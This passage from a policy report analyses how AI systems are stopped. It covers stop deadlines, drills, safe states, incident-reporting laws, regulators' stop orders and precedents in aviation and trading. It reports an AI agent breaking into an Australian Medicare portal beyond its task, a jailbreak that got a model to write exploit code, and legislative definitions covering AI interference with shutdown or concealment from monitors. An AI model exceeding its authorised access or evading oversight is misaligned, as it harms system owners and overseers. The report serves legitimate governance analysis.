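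The figure for legal authority is also fragile. The two AI models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of incidents. Their instructions were to treat deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, and Claude cited that rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 cases. If those cases count as technical gaps instead, because platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, the legal share falls from 80% to 28%. The database also misses many quiet, successful stops, which makes stopping look rarer than it is. The study recorded whether something stopped each system but not how long the stop took, so it can't show how much time a faster switch would save.

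Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments helps explain why so few built-in stops exist. Of the seven with binding stop rules, only three cover stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization" and Vietnam's AI law. The other four provide for suspending a service or someone's use of it. Under the Korean law, firms must activate an emergency shutdown when a government agency asks them to in order to prevent imminent harm to life, unless they have good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that they build a shutdown function, and a firm without one would seem to have a good excuse. The survey leaves out laws for particular activities such as driving, where binding rules on stopping are older and more detailed.

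### Deadlines for carrying out a stop

Two American laws do set a time limit. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, published without the consent of the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. California's SB 942 requires providers of large generative systems to make those systems able to mark their output as AI-made. If a provider learns that a business customer has altered a licensed system so that it can no longer do this, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the licence.

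Both periods start only after someone has detected the problem. The 48 hours run from a valid request, which the victim makes, and the platform spends part of that time checking that the request is genuine. The 96 hours run from the provider's discovery to the revocation, which is a legal act. The customer must then stop using the system, but the law sets no deadline for that, and a copy on the customer's own servers may still be running when the 96 hours are over. Among the binding halting provisions that Perez reproduces, the 96-hour provision is still the only one that gives a firm a limit in hours. Article 79 of the AI Act gives a firm at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system after an authority orders it to. Most of the other provisions use words such as "promptly" or set no time limit.

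A 96-hour limit also would not have sped up OpenAI's 24-hour rollback or the lender's two-hour shutdown. It would help with firms that would otherwise do nothing, which may be most of the problem with intimate images. For an agent that moves money, the limit would have to be in minutes. EU rules are stricter still for trading firms, whose kill functions must be able to cancel unexecuted orders immediately.

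Perez suggests another measure, which is to delay the moment when an agent's actions become final. A bank could hold an agent's payments for a time, and a database could keep deleted records recoverable. If harm arises at a steady rate h, the fault lasts T hours and the hold lasts w hours, staff who cancel everything still on hold reduce the harm to

h × (T − w), or zero if w is longer than T

If the wholesaler's agent pays forgers €1,000 an hour for 30 hours before it is stopped, the loss is €30,000 without a hold and €6,000 with a 24-hour hold. The hold saves the difference because payments from the last 24 hours can still be cancelled. It works whichever of the four stages was slow, which helps when nobody knows in advance where the delay will be. However, honest suppliers get their money a day late. Holds suit payments and deletions better than emergency dispatch, where the delay itself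 could kill someone.

### When the stop does harm

Shutting down a machine can be more dangerous than letting it run. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. The engineer set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut it down. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains.

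An agent stopped partway through a task can leave the same kind of danger behind. If an agent raises a patient's dose in the pharmacy system and is stopped before it updates the chart on the ward, the nurses are left with a wrong chart. Safety standards for machinery distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off. Agents need both kinds. In a controlled stop, the program would start nothing new, finish or undo the current step, give up its passwords and leave a list of unfinished work for a person. If this takes five minutes, a controlled stop is better only when the agent would do less damage in that time than a half-finished step would.

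The AI Act could require this by defining a safe state for systems that act through tools. A general definition might require that no action is half done, no instruction is still waiting to run, and a named person has the list of what remains. Some systems would need their own rules. For the hospital tool that ranks emergency patients, a safe state must include a way for nurses to rank them, so a blank screen isn't enough. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service while an AI system is off.

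Attackers can target a stop control. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Anyone who steals access to the stop control of an AI service with millions of users can turn the service off. An operator could require two people to approve a full shutdown but let one person suspend a single account, since a wrong suspension does far less damage.

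### Drills and measured stop times

None of the binding halting provisions that Perez reproduces requires a firm to practise stopping a system. Practice seems to help even with the simplest control. After the death on the Massachusetts escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, it was stopped within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February. Two accidents are weak evidence, since different people were standing nearby, but the campaign was cheap.

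For an AI system, a drill would measure the time from the order until the firm has confirmed that the last copy has stopped. The confirmation matters because small failure rates add up. If a service runs 1,000 copies and each obeys the stop command with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them stop is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the control panel only shows that the stop command was sent, operators may not notice copies of the system that are still running. A drill would reveal those copies, as well as which actions were still waiting to run and how long a safe restart takes.

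A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop control works. A firm that practises every month for a year without a failure can be 95% confident only that its control fails less than about 22% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence, it needs about 300 successes in a row. A lender can't realistically run that many drills on its branches, but a firm can start 300 harmless agent tasks and stop them all in an afternoon. Drills on single agents can therefore give a good estimate of the failure rate, while drills on a whole service mainly reveal missing passwords, outdated instructions and unlisted copies.

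Microsoft's internal *Responsible AI Standard* of 2022 already requires developers to state how long a rollback or feature shutdown takes to reach every copy of a system. The AI Act could make this a legal duty by requiring providers to measure the stop time and include it in the instructions for use. Hospitals and banks could then compare products by stop time. Deployers would repeat the test on their own installations once a year and after major updates, because the provider can't know how each deployer has connected the system to other systems.

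A stop time declared by each firm suits AI better than one legal limit for all systems. A one-hour limit might have forced OpenAI to choose between breaking the law and risking a failure of ChatGPT. But firms can declare a time they can easily meet, so authorities would need the power to reject a stop time that is too long for the harm the system can do. Firms can also rehearse on a quiet morning with their best engineers at hand, so some drills should be unannounced and take place at night.

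Smaller organisations will object to the disruption, with good reason. A clinic can't switch off its scheduling system in the middle of the day, but it could test one department at a time or use a planned maintenance window. A drill is riskiest for the hospital with the emergency tool, but that hospital would also learn the most from it. Nurses who have relied on the ranking for two years may have become slow at doing it themselves, and it is safer to discover this in an hour of practice with extra staff on duty than in a real failure on a Saturday night.

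## The regulator's own delay: incident reports and stop orders

When a firm won't stop its own system, or doesn't know that it should, a public authority may have to stop it. In Perez's study, administrative or executive orders interrupted the second-largest number of harmful incidents, after private firms' own decisions. But an authority has to detect, diagnose and decide for itself, and it usually starts later than the firm.

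### How an authority reaches a stop

An authority's detection stage ends when a report or complaint reaches an official who can act on it. Diagnosis and decision follow as they do in a firm, until someone signs the order. Actuation ends when the firm has carried out the order, so the authority's actuation time includes the firm's.

The invented lender shows how long this could take in the EU. Suppose the wrongful rejections breach discrimination law, which makes the fault a serious incident, but the lender and the vendor dispute this and leave the system running. Staff notice the problem on day 3, and the vendor may report it as late as day 18. Article 73(8) of the EU AI Act then gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures, so the order could come on day 25. Under Article 79, the authority can give the firm up to 15 working days (three weeks) to comply. The system could run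 until day 46, whereas the lender's own staff would have stopped it within about four days.

All these periods are maximums, and a good authority would act faster. If legislators cut the reporting period from 15 days to 3, the system would stop on day 34. If they instead cut the firm's time to comply from three weeks to one day, it would stop on day 26. In this example, the time allowed for compliance matters more than the reporting period, where public debate tends to concentrate.

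The seven-day limit also conflicts with the firm's right to be heard. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which governs orders under Article 79, normally gives a firm at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. An authority can therefore issue a binding order within seven days only if it treats the case as urgent and hears the firm afterwards. Officials will do this readily after a death but will hesitate over a disputed rejection rate, and may argue that opening an investigation is itself an appropriate measure. That argument is weak, because Article 73(8) refers to a provision on withdrawing and recalling dangerous products, but no court has settled the point.

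### Reporting deadlines

A reporting deadline runs from when the firm becomes aware of an incident, so it shortens the authority's detection stage but not the firm's. It may speed up the firm's decision a little, because a firm that has 72 hours to report needs a quick route from its engineers to its managers, and managers who hear of a fault sooner can stop the system sooner.

The table lists the main deadlines for AI incidents. Two come from bills in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 9917 and the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026).

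| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident | Applies since August 2026 on its wording, though providers can dispute this |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved | Voluntary |
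| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| H.R. 9917 | 15 days | The firm becomes aware of the incident | Introduced in July 2026, not enacted |
| H.R. 9477 | 7 days at most; sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | The developer knows, or reasonably believes, that a reportable event has occurred | Introduced, not enacted |

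Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028.

Article 73 gives a provider at most fifteen days to report an incident, and requires it to report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A provider that diagnoses slowly can therefore use most of the fifteen days. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025, but the Commission released only a draft, in September 2025.

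Nearly all these rules accept an unfinished report, so uncertainty is a poor reason to delay. H.R. 9477 requires supplements as new facts come in. Signatories of the EU code send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, goes further and fixes the steps in advance, with an early warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. That is probably the best model for AI, because the first message only has to include a warning that something is wrong and a contact for the authority to call.

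The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. H.R. 9917 covers unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or causes $100 million of damage. Outside structured testing, it also covers interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and a model's pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. H.R. 9477 covers attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, as well as near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious. A firm would file many more reports under H.R. 9477, including some on faults it could still fix before they hurt anyone. Reports must also give the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered the problem. An inspector could compare that date with the firm's internal messages, which makes the reporting deadline harder to manipulate.

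### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a public statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

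| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
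| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies have been told | 92 |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. A 15-day deadline would have brought the email forward by 14 days, to 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 26 days, to 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days. OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective search of billions of training and evaluation runs, so only better monitoring could have found it sooner.

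The delay in reporting did little to prolong the agent's own conduct. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of lasting access to the server, or that the agent had seen patient records. But the portal had a flaw that let anyone run commands on the server without a password, and OpenAI knew about it for those 29 days while the agency did not. An earlier report would have let the agency repair the flaw sooner, whether or not any agent was still running.

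According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised on 29 September. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four public bodies whose websites or systems were involved: Services Australia, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health, and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

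The government was slow as well. The email went unread for almost 36 hours until the daily inbox check, and work to verify the flaw began only after the weekend. Ministers' advisers and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it for nine days. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but according to Bot Mutiny the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days later. Legislators who shorten a reporting deadline to 72 hours should therefore also pay for someone to read the reports at night and at weekends.

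Probably none of the rules in the table would have covered this breach. The AI Act applies to high-risk systems on the EU market. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers, so a break-in that hurt nobody probably falls outside it. Under H.R. 9917, OpenAI could have argued that the agent was in structured testing, because the breach happened during internal training and evaluation. H.R. 9477 excludes behaviour only if it arose solely from an evaluation designed to provoke it. The agent's task was about medical spending and was not designed to provoke hacking, so the bill would have covered the breach if the Commerce Secretary had designated the model as one that developers must report on.

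Even then the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, which could share it with other American agencies but would not have to pass it on to the Australian government. Most incident laws likewise speed up the authority's detection but leave the victim to find out from somebody else. Legislators could add a separate duty to warn the owner of any system that an agent has entered, within a day or two of discovering the entry. Security researchers already routinely warn owners when they find flaws, so the added burden would be small.

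### Powers to order a stop

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority gives the firm a deadline to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the firm does nothing, the authority bans or restricts the system in that country. Other member states then have three months to object, and if one does, the Commission decides within six months whether the measure was justified. A hospital in Lyon could therefore keep using a tool that Austria has banned, unless the French authority acts too. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous.

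Article 93 gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. The article sets no time limit for the dialogue or the request. This open-ended process suits a disagreement about a model's safety documents, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is emptying bank accounts.

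The emergency order in the U.S. House of Representatives bill, H.R. 9917, is faster. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. The Secretary must first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The firm must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as it can, and confirm its compliance. Officials check the confirmation by audit or inspection. These last two steps address the problem of copies that keep running after a control panel shows that the shutdown succeeded.

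A firm that disagrees has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not rule within five days, the petition counts as refused. The firm can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order can cost a firm up to $20 million a day. That is nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a firm that just meets the bill's threshold of $500 million a year. A firm with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $20 million in under four hours.

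Officials can use the emergency power only after a covered incident has occurred. If they learned that a model was about to help attackers switch off a power grid, they could not yet use it. This limit reduces the risk of abuse but delays the authority's decision until after the first harm. The graduated steps that the Secretary must consider are already meant for credible risks, so Congress could extend the emergency power to such risks by changing a few words.

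Korea's intelligent informatization law provides for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, so officials can ask for one before anyone has died. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a firm to stop or correct a violation that an investigation has uncovered. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won (around €18,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines in the first year, so a large firm might well find it cheaper to carry on.

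Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must promptly repair, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident and notify the authority. The authority can require a suspension, withdrawal or new assessment if necessary. The system may already have stopped by the time the authority receives the notice.

A proposal in the UK Parliament would give ministers powers over data centres. An order to a data centre doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, or on officials knowing which copy of which model is at fault. But one building may also host a hospital's records, a payroll service and several thousand unrelated websites, so cutting off a whole site is a last resort for cases in which the developer can't or won't stop its own system. Even then, copies in other countries would keep running.

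### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable 5 give information that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. The government heard almost by accident on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, and the two spoke the same day.

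Anthropic says a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday. The letter used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to require government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that users had lost access by about 10 pm. The stop came little more than a day after Jassy's warning, and actuation took less than five hours of that time.

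The two sides disagree about most of what happened in between.

| Question | Officials, or people close to them | Anthropic, or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the company have? | Officials spent hours asking it to withdraw the model; one account mentions 24 hours | A call at 1 pm on Friday gave it 90 minutes |
| Did it refuse to act? | Yes: it would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
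| Had the government agreed to the release? | Anthropic had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity | It had explicit approval |
| What was the danger? | The jailbreak and, by one account, suspected access by a group linked to China | A narrow technique that other models could match; nobody had raised Chinese access |

The 24-hour claim comes from Digital Today, which relays a Politico report. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person for the suspicion about China, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that it was unclear what evidence supported it. Axios' *They screwed us* reports the dispute over approval. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because the letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government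 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The evidence about the jailbreak is better, though most of it comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's prompts led the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, some much weaker and two from OpenAI, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings.

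A government laboratory could have run the same comparison in a day or so, before the order or immediately after it. Officials completed detection and decision very quickly but left most of the diagnosis until later. That sequence can be right, as with the lender's early stop, but only if somebody diagnoses the problem quickly once the system is off and reverses the stop if the alarm turns out to be weak. Here the government let Mythos 5 return for some US organisations on 26 June (more than 100, according to Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but the controls lasted until 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July, more than eighteen days after the takedown.

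In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. An order to build such a filter within two weeks, while the model kept running, might have achieved the same result with far less disruption. Officials would have had to accept some risk in the meantime and trust a company whose chief executive, they thought, had dismissed their concerns.

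The order also stopped far more than its text covered, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign nationals from its other users. A firm can stop part of its service only if its controls can separate that part from the rest, so an authority that wants narrow orders has to ask in advance what each firm can isolate, whether by country, customer or type of request.

### Grounding the 737 MAX

In a comparable case from aviation, the fast order was right. On 29 October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another new 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading, but nobody had established this for the Ethiopian flight when authorities had to decide whether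 to ground the aircraft.

| Authority | Grounding took effect | Hours after the crash | Evidence it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's civil aviation authority | 11 March, 6 pm in Beijing | 28 | Two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency | 12 March, 7 pm GMT | 61 | Similar causes might have contributed to both crashes |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 March, afternoon in Washington | About 85 | Satellite tracking data and wreckage that linked the two flights |

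China grounded the aircraft because the two crashes looked similar. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, said on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding, then grounded it the next day when it had better data. China's approach resembles OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard for Astra, in which doubt is a reason to act.

The extra 57 hours were probably not very dangerous. The worldwide fleet was making roughly 8,600 flights a week and had crashed twice in something like 650,000 flights. At that rate, if the whole fleet had kept flying for another 57 hours, the chance of a third crash would have been

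8,600 × (57 / 168) × (2 / 650,000) ≈ 0.9%

With about 170 people on a flight, the expected loss is around one and a half lives. That still far outweighs the benefit of sparing airlines two days of cancelled flights, and it would have been reason enough to ground the aircraft at once.

The much larger delay came between the two crashes. Counted from the Lion Air crash, China took 133 days to ground the aircraft and the United States took 135. The two-day difference in March 2019 became the best-known part of the story, but it was less than 2% of the delay. The FAA knew about the software by November 2018 and sent pilots instructions for dealing with it. In December its own analysts estimated that, if nobody fixed the software, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. By then the agency had detected the problem and largely diagnosed it, but it let the aircraft keep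 flying while Boeing worked on a repair because it believed informed pilots would cope. A criterion fixed in advance, such as grounding the fleet if the estimated number of future crashes exceeds a set maximum, might have prevented the second crash.

Regulators took much longer to lift the grounding than to impose it. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and the European agency in January 2021. China, which had grounded it first, waited longest, and its airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, and airlines and passengers lost the use of several hundred aircraft. Few people now think the grounding was an error, but these losses show why an authority will hesitate before it issues a stop order.

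### What a fast order can get wrong

The lender's calculation for an early stop also shows when an authority should lift an order. With p again as the chance that the danger is real, and h and c as the daily harm of a real fault and the daily cost of a needless stop, the order is worth keeping as long as

p × h > (1 − p) × c

which means as long as p is greater than c / (h + c). Suppose h is €30 million and c is €10 million, so that p must exceed 25%. An official who thinks there is a 40% chance of real danger should stop the system at once, on thin evidence, and would be right to. If two days of testing then cut the chance to 10%, each further day of the order costs a net €6 million in expectation (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30). Sixteen more days would cost €96 million. The mistake in such a case would be keeping the order in place after the tests.

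Emergency orders should therefore expire. If an order lapsed after three days unless the authority renewed it with written evidence, officials could act within an hour but would have to finish diagnosis by the end of the week. The Fable 5 order would have needed about six renewals. No provision of H.R. 9917 makes an order lapse. Under its petition procedure, Anthropic would have received an answer within seven days, by 19 June, but from the department that issued the order. Expiry also carries a risk, because an authority with four technical staff may fail to assemble its evidence in three days, and a dangerous system would then return by default. A longer first period, perhaps ten days, would suit a small authority better.

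Officials also weigh these errors unevenly, because the public will blame them if a system they leave running causes a disaster, whereas stopping a harmless one harms its users and its maker. According to Anthropic's statement, hundreds of millions of people lost access. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said publicly that hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using the model. They had no vote in the decision and no warning. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which reduced the disruption, but a hospital can't move a tested procedure to a different model overnight.

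Compensation for mistaken orders would make authorities consider these costs, but H.R. 9917 provides none. Full compensation would go too far, since officials who feared a bill of several hundred million euros might not act in a real emergency. A more workable rule would compensate users and firms only if a reviewer found that the authority had no reasonable basis for the order, or had kept it in force after that basis no longer existed.

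Emergency powers are harder to guard against abuse than against error. Before the Fable 5 order, the Trump administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The White House says the disputes are unrelated, which may be true. But one source close to the administration told Axios that, without a technical fix, the outcome might depend on a change of attitude at the company. An emergency power that can depend on whether officials feel respected is dangerous whoever holds it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the export-control letter was on very shaky legal ground. A court might have agreed, but US law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, and Anthropic had its models back before any court could have ruled.

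Published reasons and a published standard would help. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four points: how much capability the technique adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could adopt something similar for deciding when to halt a system. The Fable 5 finding would have scored close to zero on the first point, because other models could do the same. The companies shouldn't control the scoring, though, since they would be judging their own products and their competitors'. According to Axios, at least five companies besides Amazon called officials about Fable 5 on 11 and 12 June, and a rival gains when the government withdraws a competing product.

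Fast orders may also discourage firms from making the reports that authorities rely on. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned after the order that AI developers might become less open with the government about their models. A firm that expects a 90-minute ultimatum will hesitate to volunteer a weakness. H.R. 9477 partly addresses this by barring the government from using a developer's report to punish or regulate it, unless officials need the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The exception is necessary because reports would be of little use to an authority that couldn't act on imminent danger. But it still allows the kind of order that firms fear, so the protection will reassure them only if orders are short, reasoned and open to challenge.

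## Algorithmic trading: a field with rules for every stage

On a stock exchange, even a government order that gave a firm 90 minutes to comply would come far too late, so financial law relies on trading firms and exchanges to stop faulty systems themselves. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one feature of an order, such as its price, size or timing. Many of these programs are not AI, but like AI agents they act on their own and can do harm faster than people can follow. The rules for them cover every stage from detection to actuation, and regulators have published detailed accounts of how two large firms failed to stop their systems in time.

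### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its order router bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

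The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. The old code could no longer tell when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked this and hadn't retested the code. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, they triggered the old code, which kept sending out smaller orders. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares short.

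From about 8.01 am, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old code. The e-mails could have warned Knight of the problem, but it had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When trading began at 9.30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems couldn't match to an order. Detection therefore took at most a few of the 45 minutes. But the account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which one had produced the positions. Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old code as well.

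The SEC did not say when Knight decided to disconnect the system, so the other 40 minutes or so can't be divided exactly between diagnosis, decision and actuation. Diagnosis probably took most of that time. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so it didn't decide to disconnect this one until somebody understood the fault, and it lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

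An automatic limit would have made that wait unnecessary. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected the limit to the router. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of

$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate, a connected limit would have stopped the router in about a second. Knight already had an automatic shutdown of this kind, but it covered only certain strategies of one trading group.

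### The US market access rule

The law already required Knight to have such limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

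The rule sets no time limit for an alert, a decision or a stop. It is meant to make all three unnecessary by preventing bad orders. The SEC still found that Knight should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect, and based this on the general duty to manage the risks of market access. In effect, the SEC interpreted the rule after the event as requiring a criterion for when to halt.

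Knight's reviews had not revealed the problem. In 2011 its staff listed existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October a different trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that desk's system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders.

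The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the fault had already cost the firm. The risk of a trading loss was therefore by far the stronger incentive, and even that had not made Knight connect its limits. An AI provider whose faults mostly hurt other people has a weaker incentive than Knight had.

### The EU's five-second alert

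*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific. It has applied to firms engaged in algorithmic trading since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

| Stage | Main duties | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The trader and an independent risk function monitor all algorithmic trading live, with automatic alerts | Alerts within five seconds of the event |
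| Diagnosis | The firm can identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order; it records each material software change and who approved it | High-frequency traders record each order immediately and keep the record for five years |
| Decision | Automatic limits on the price, value, volume and number of orders; a cap on repeated executions | None needed, because the limits act without a person |
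| Actuation | A "kill functionality" that can cancel any or all unexecuted orders on every exchange | Immediately |

The cap on repeated executions is the closest existing law comes to a halt criterion for an autonomous program. The firm sets in advance a number of repetitions that suits its business. After that many, the law requires the system to switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on. A cap like this on Knight's router would have stopped the faulty trading without anyone having to understand the fault.

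The regulation also covers several points that the EU AI Act does not. Firms must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, which in effect defines a safe state. They must test their shutdown arrangements every year and periodically check that people with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. But the five-second limit covers only the time until the alert appears. After that, staff must respond "in a timely manner" and the firm must take remedial action "as soon as possible". Firms must also have a kill function and a policy for using it, but they write that policy themselves.

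Once a year each firm must assess its own compliance, have its internal auditors check the report and correct any deficiencies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined these assessments at ten firms. All ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some assessments left out parts of the regulation, and at some firms the compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. The FCA obtained formal undertakings from two firms, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

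This is encouraging evidence for rules that require an automatic limit, but weaker evidence for rules that depend on judgement. The FCA did not report how quickly the ten firms act on an alert, so the review can't show whether the regulation has made people respond faster.

### Circuit breakers

Exchanges can also stop all trading at once with a market-wide circuit breaker, which takes effect when a share index moves by a fixed percentage. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

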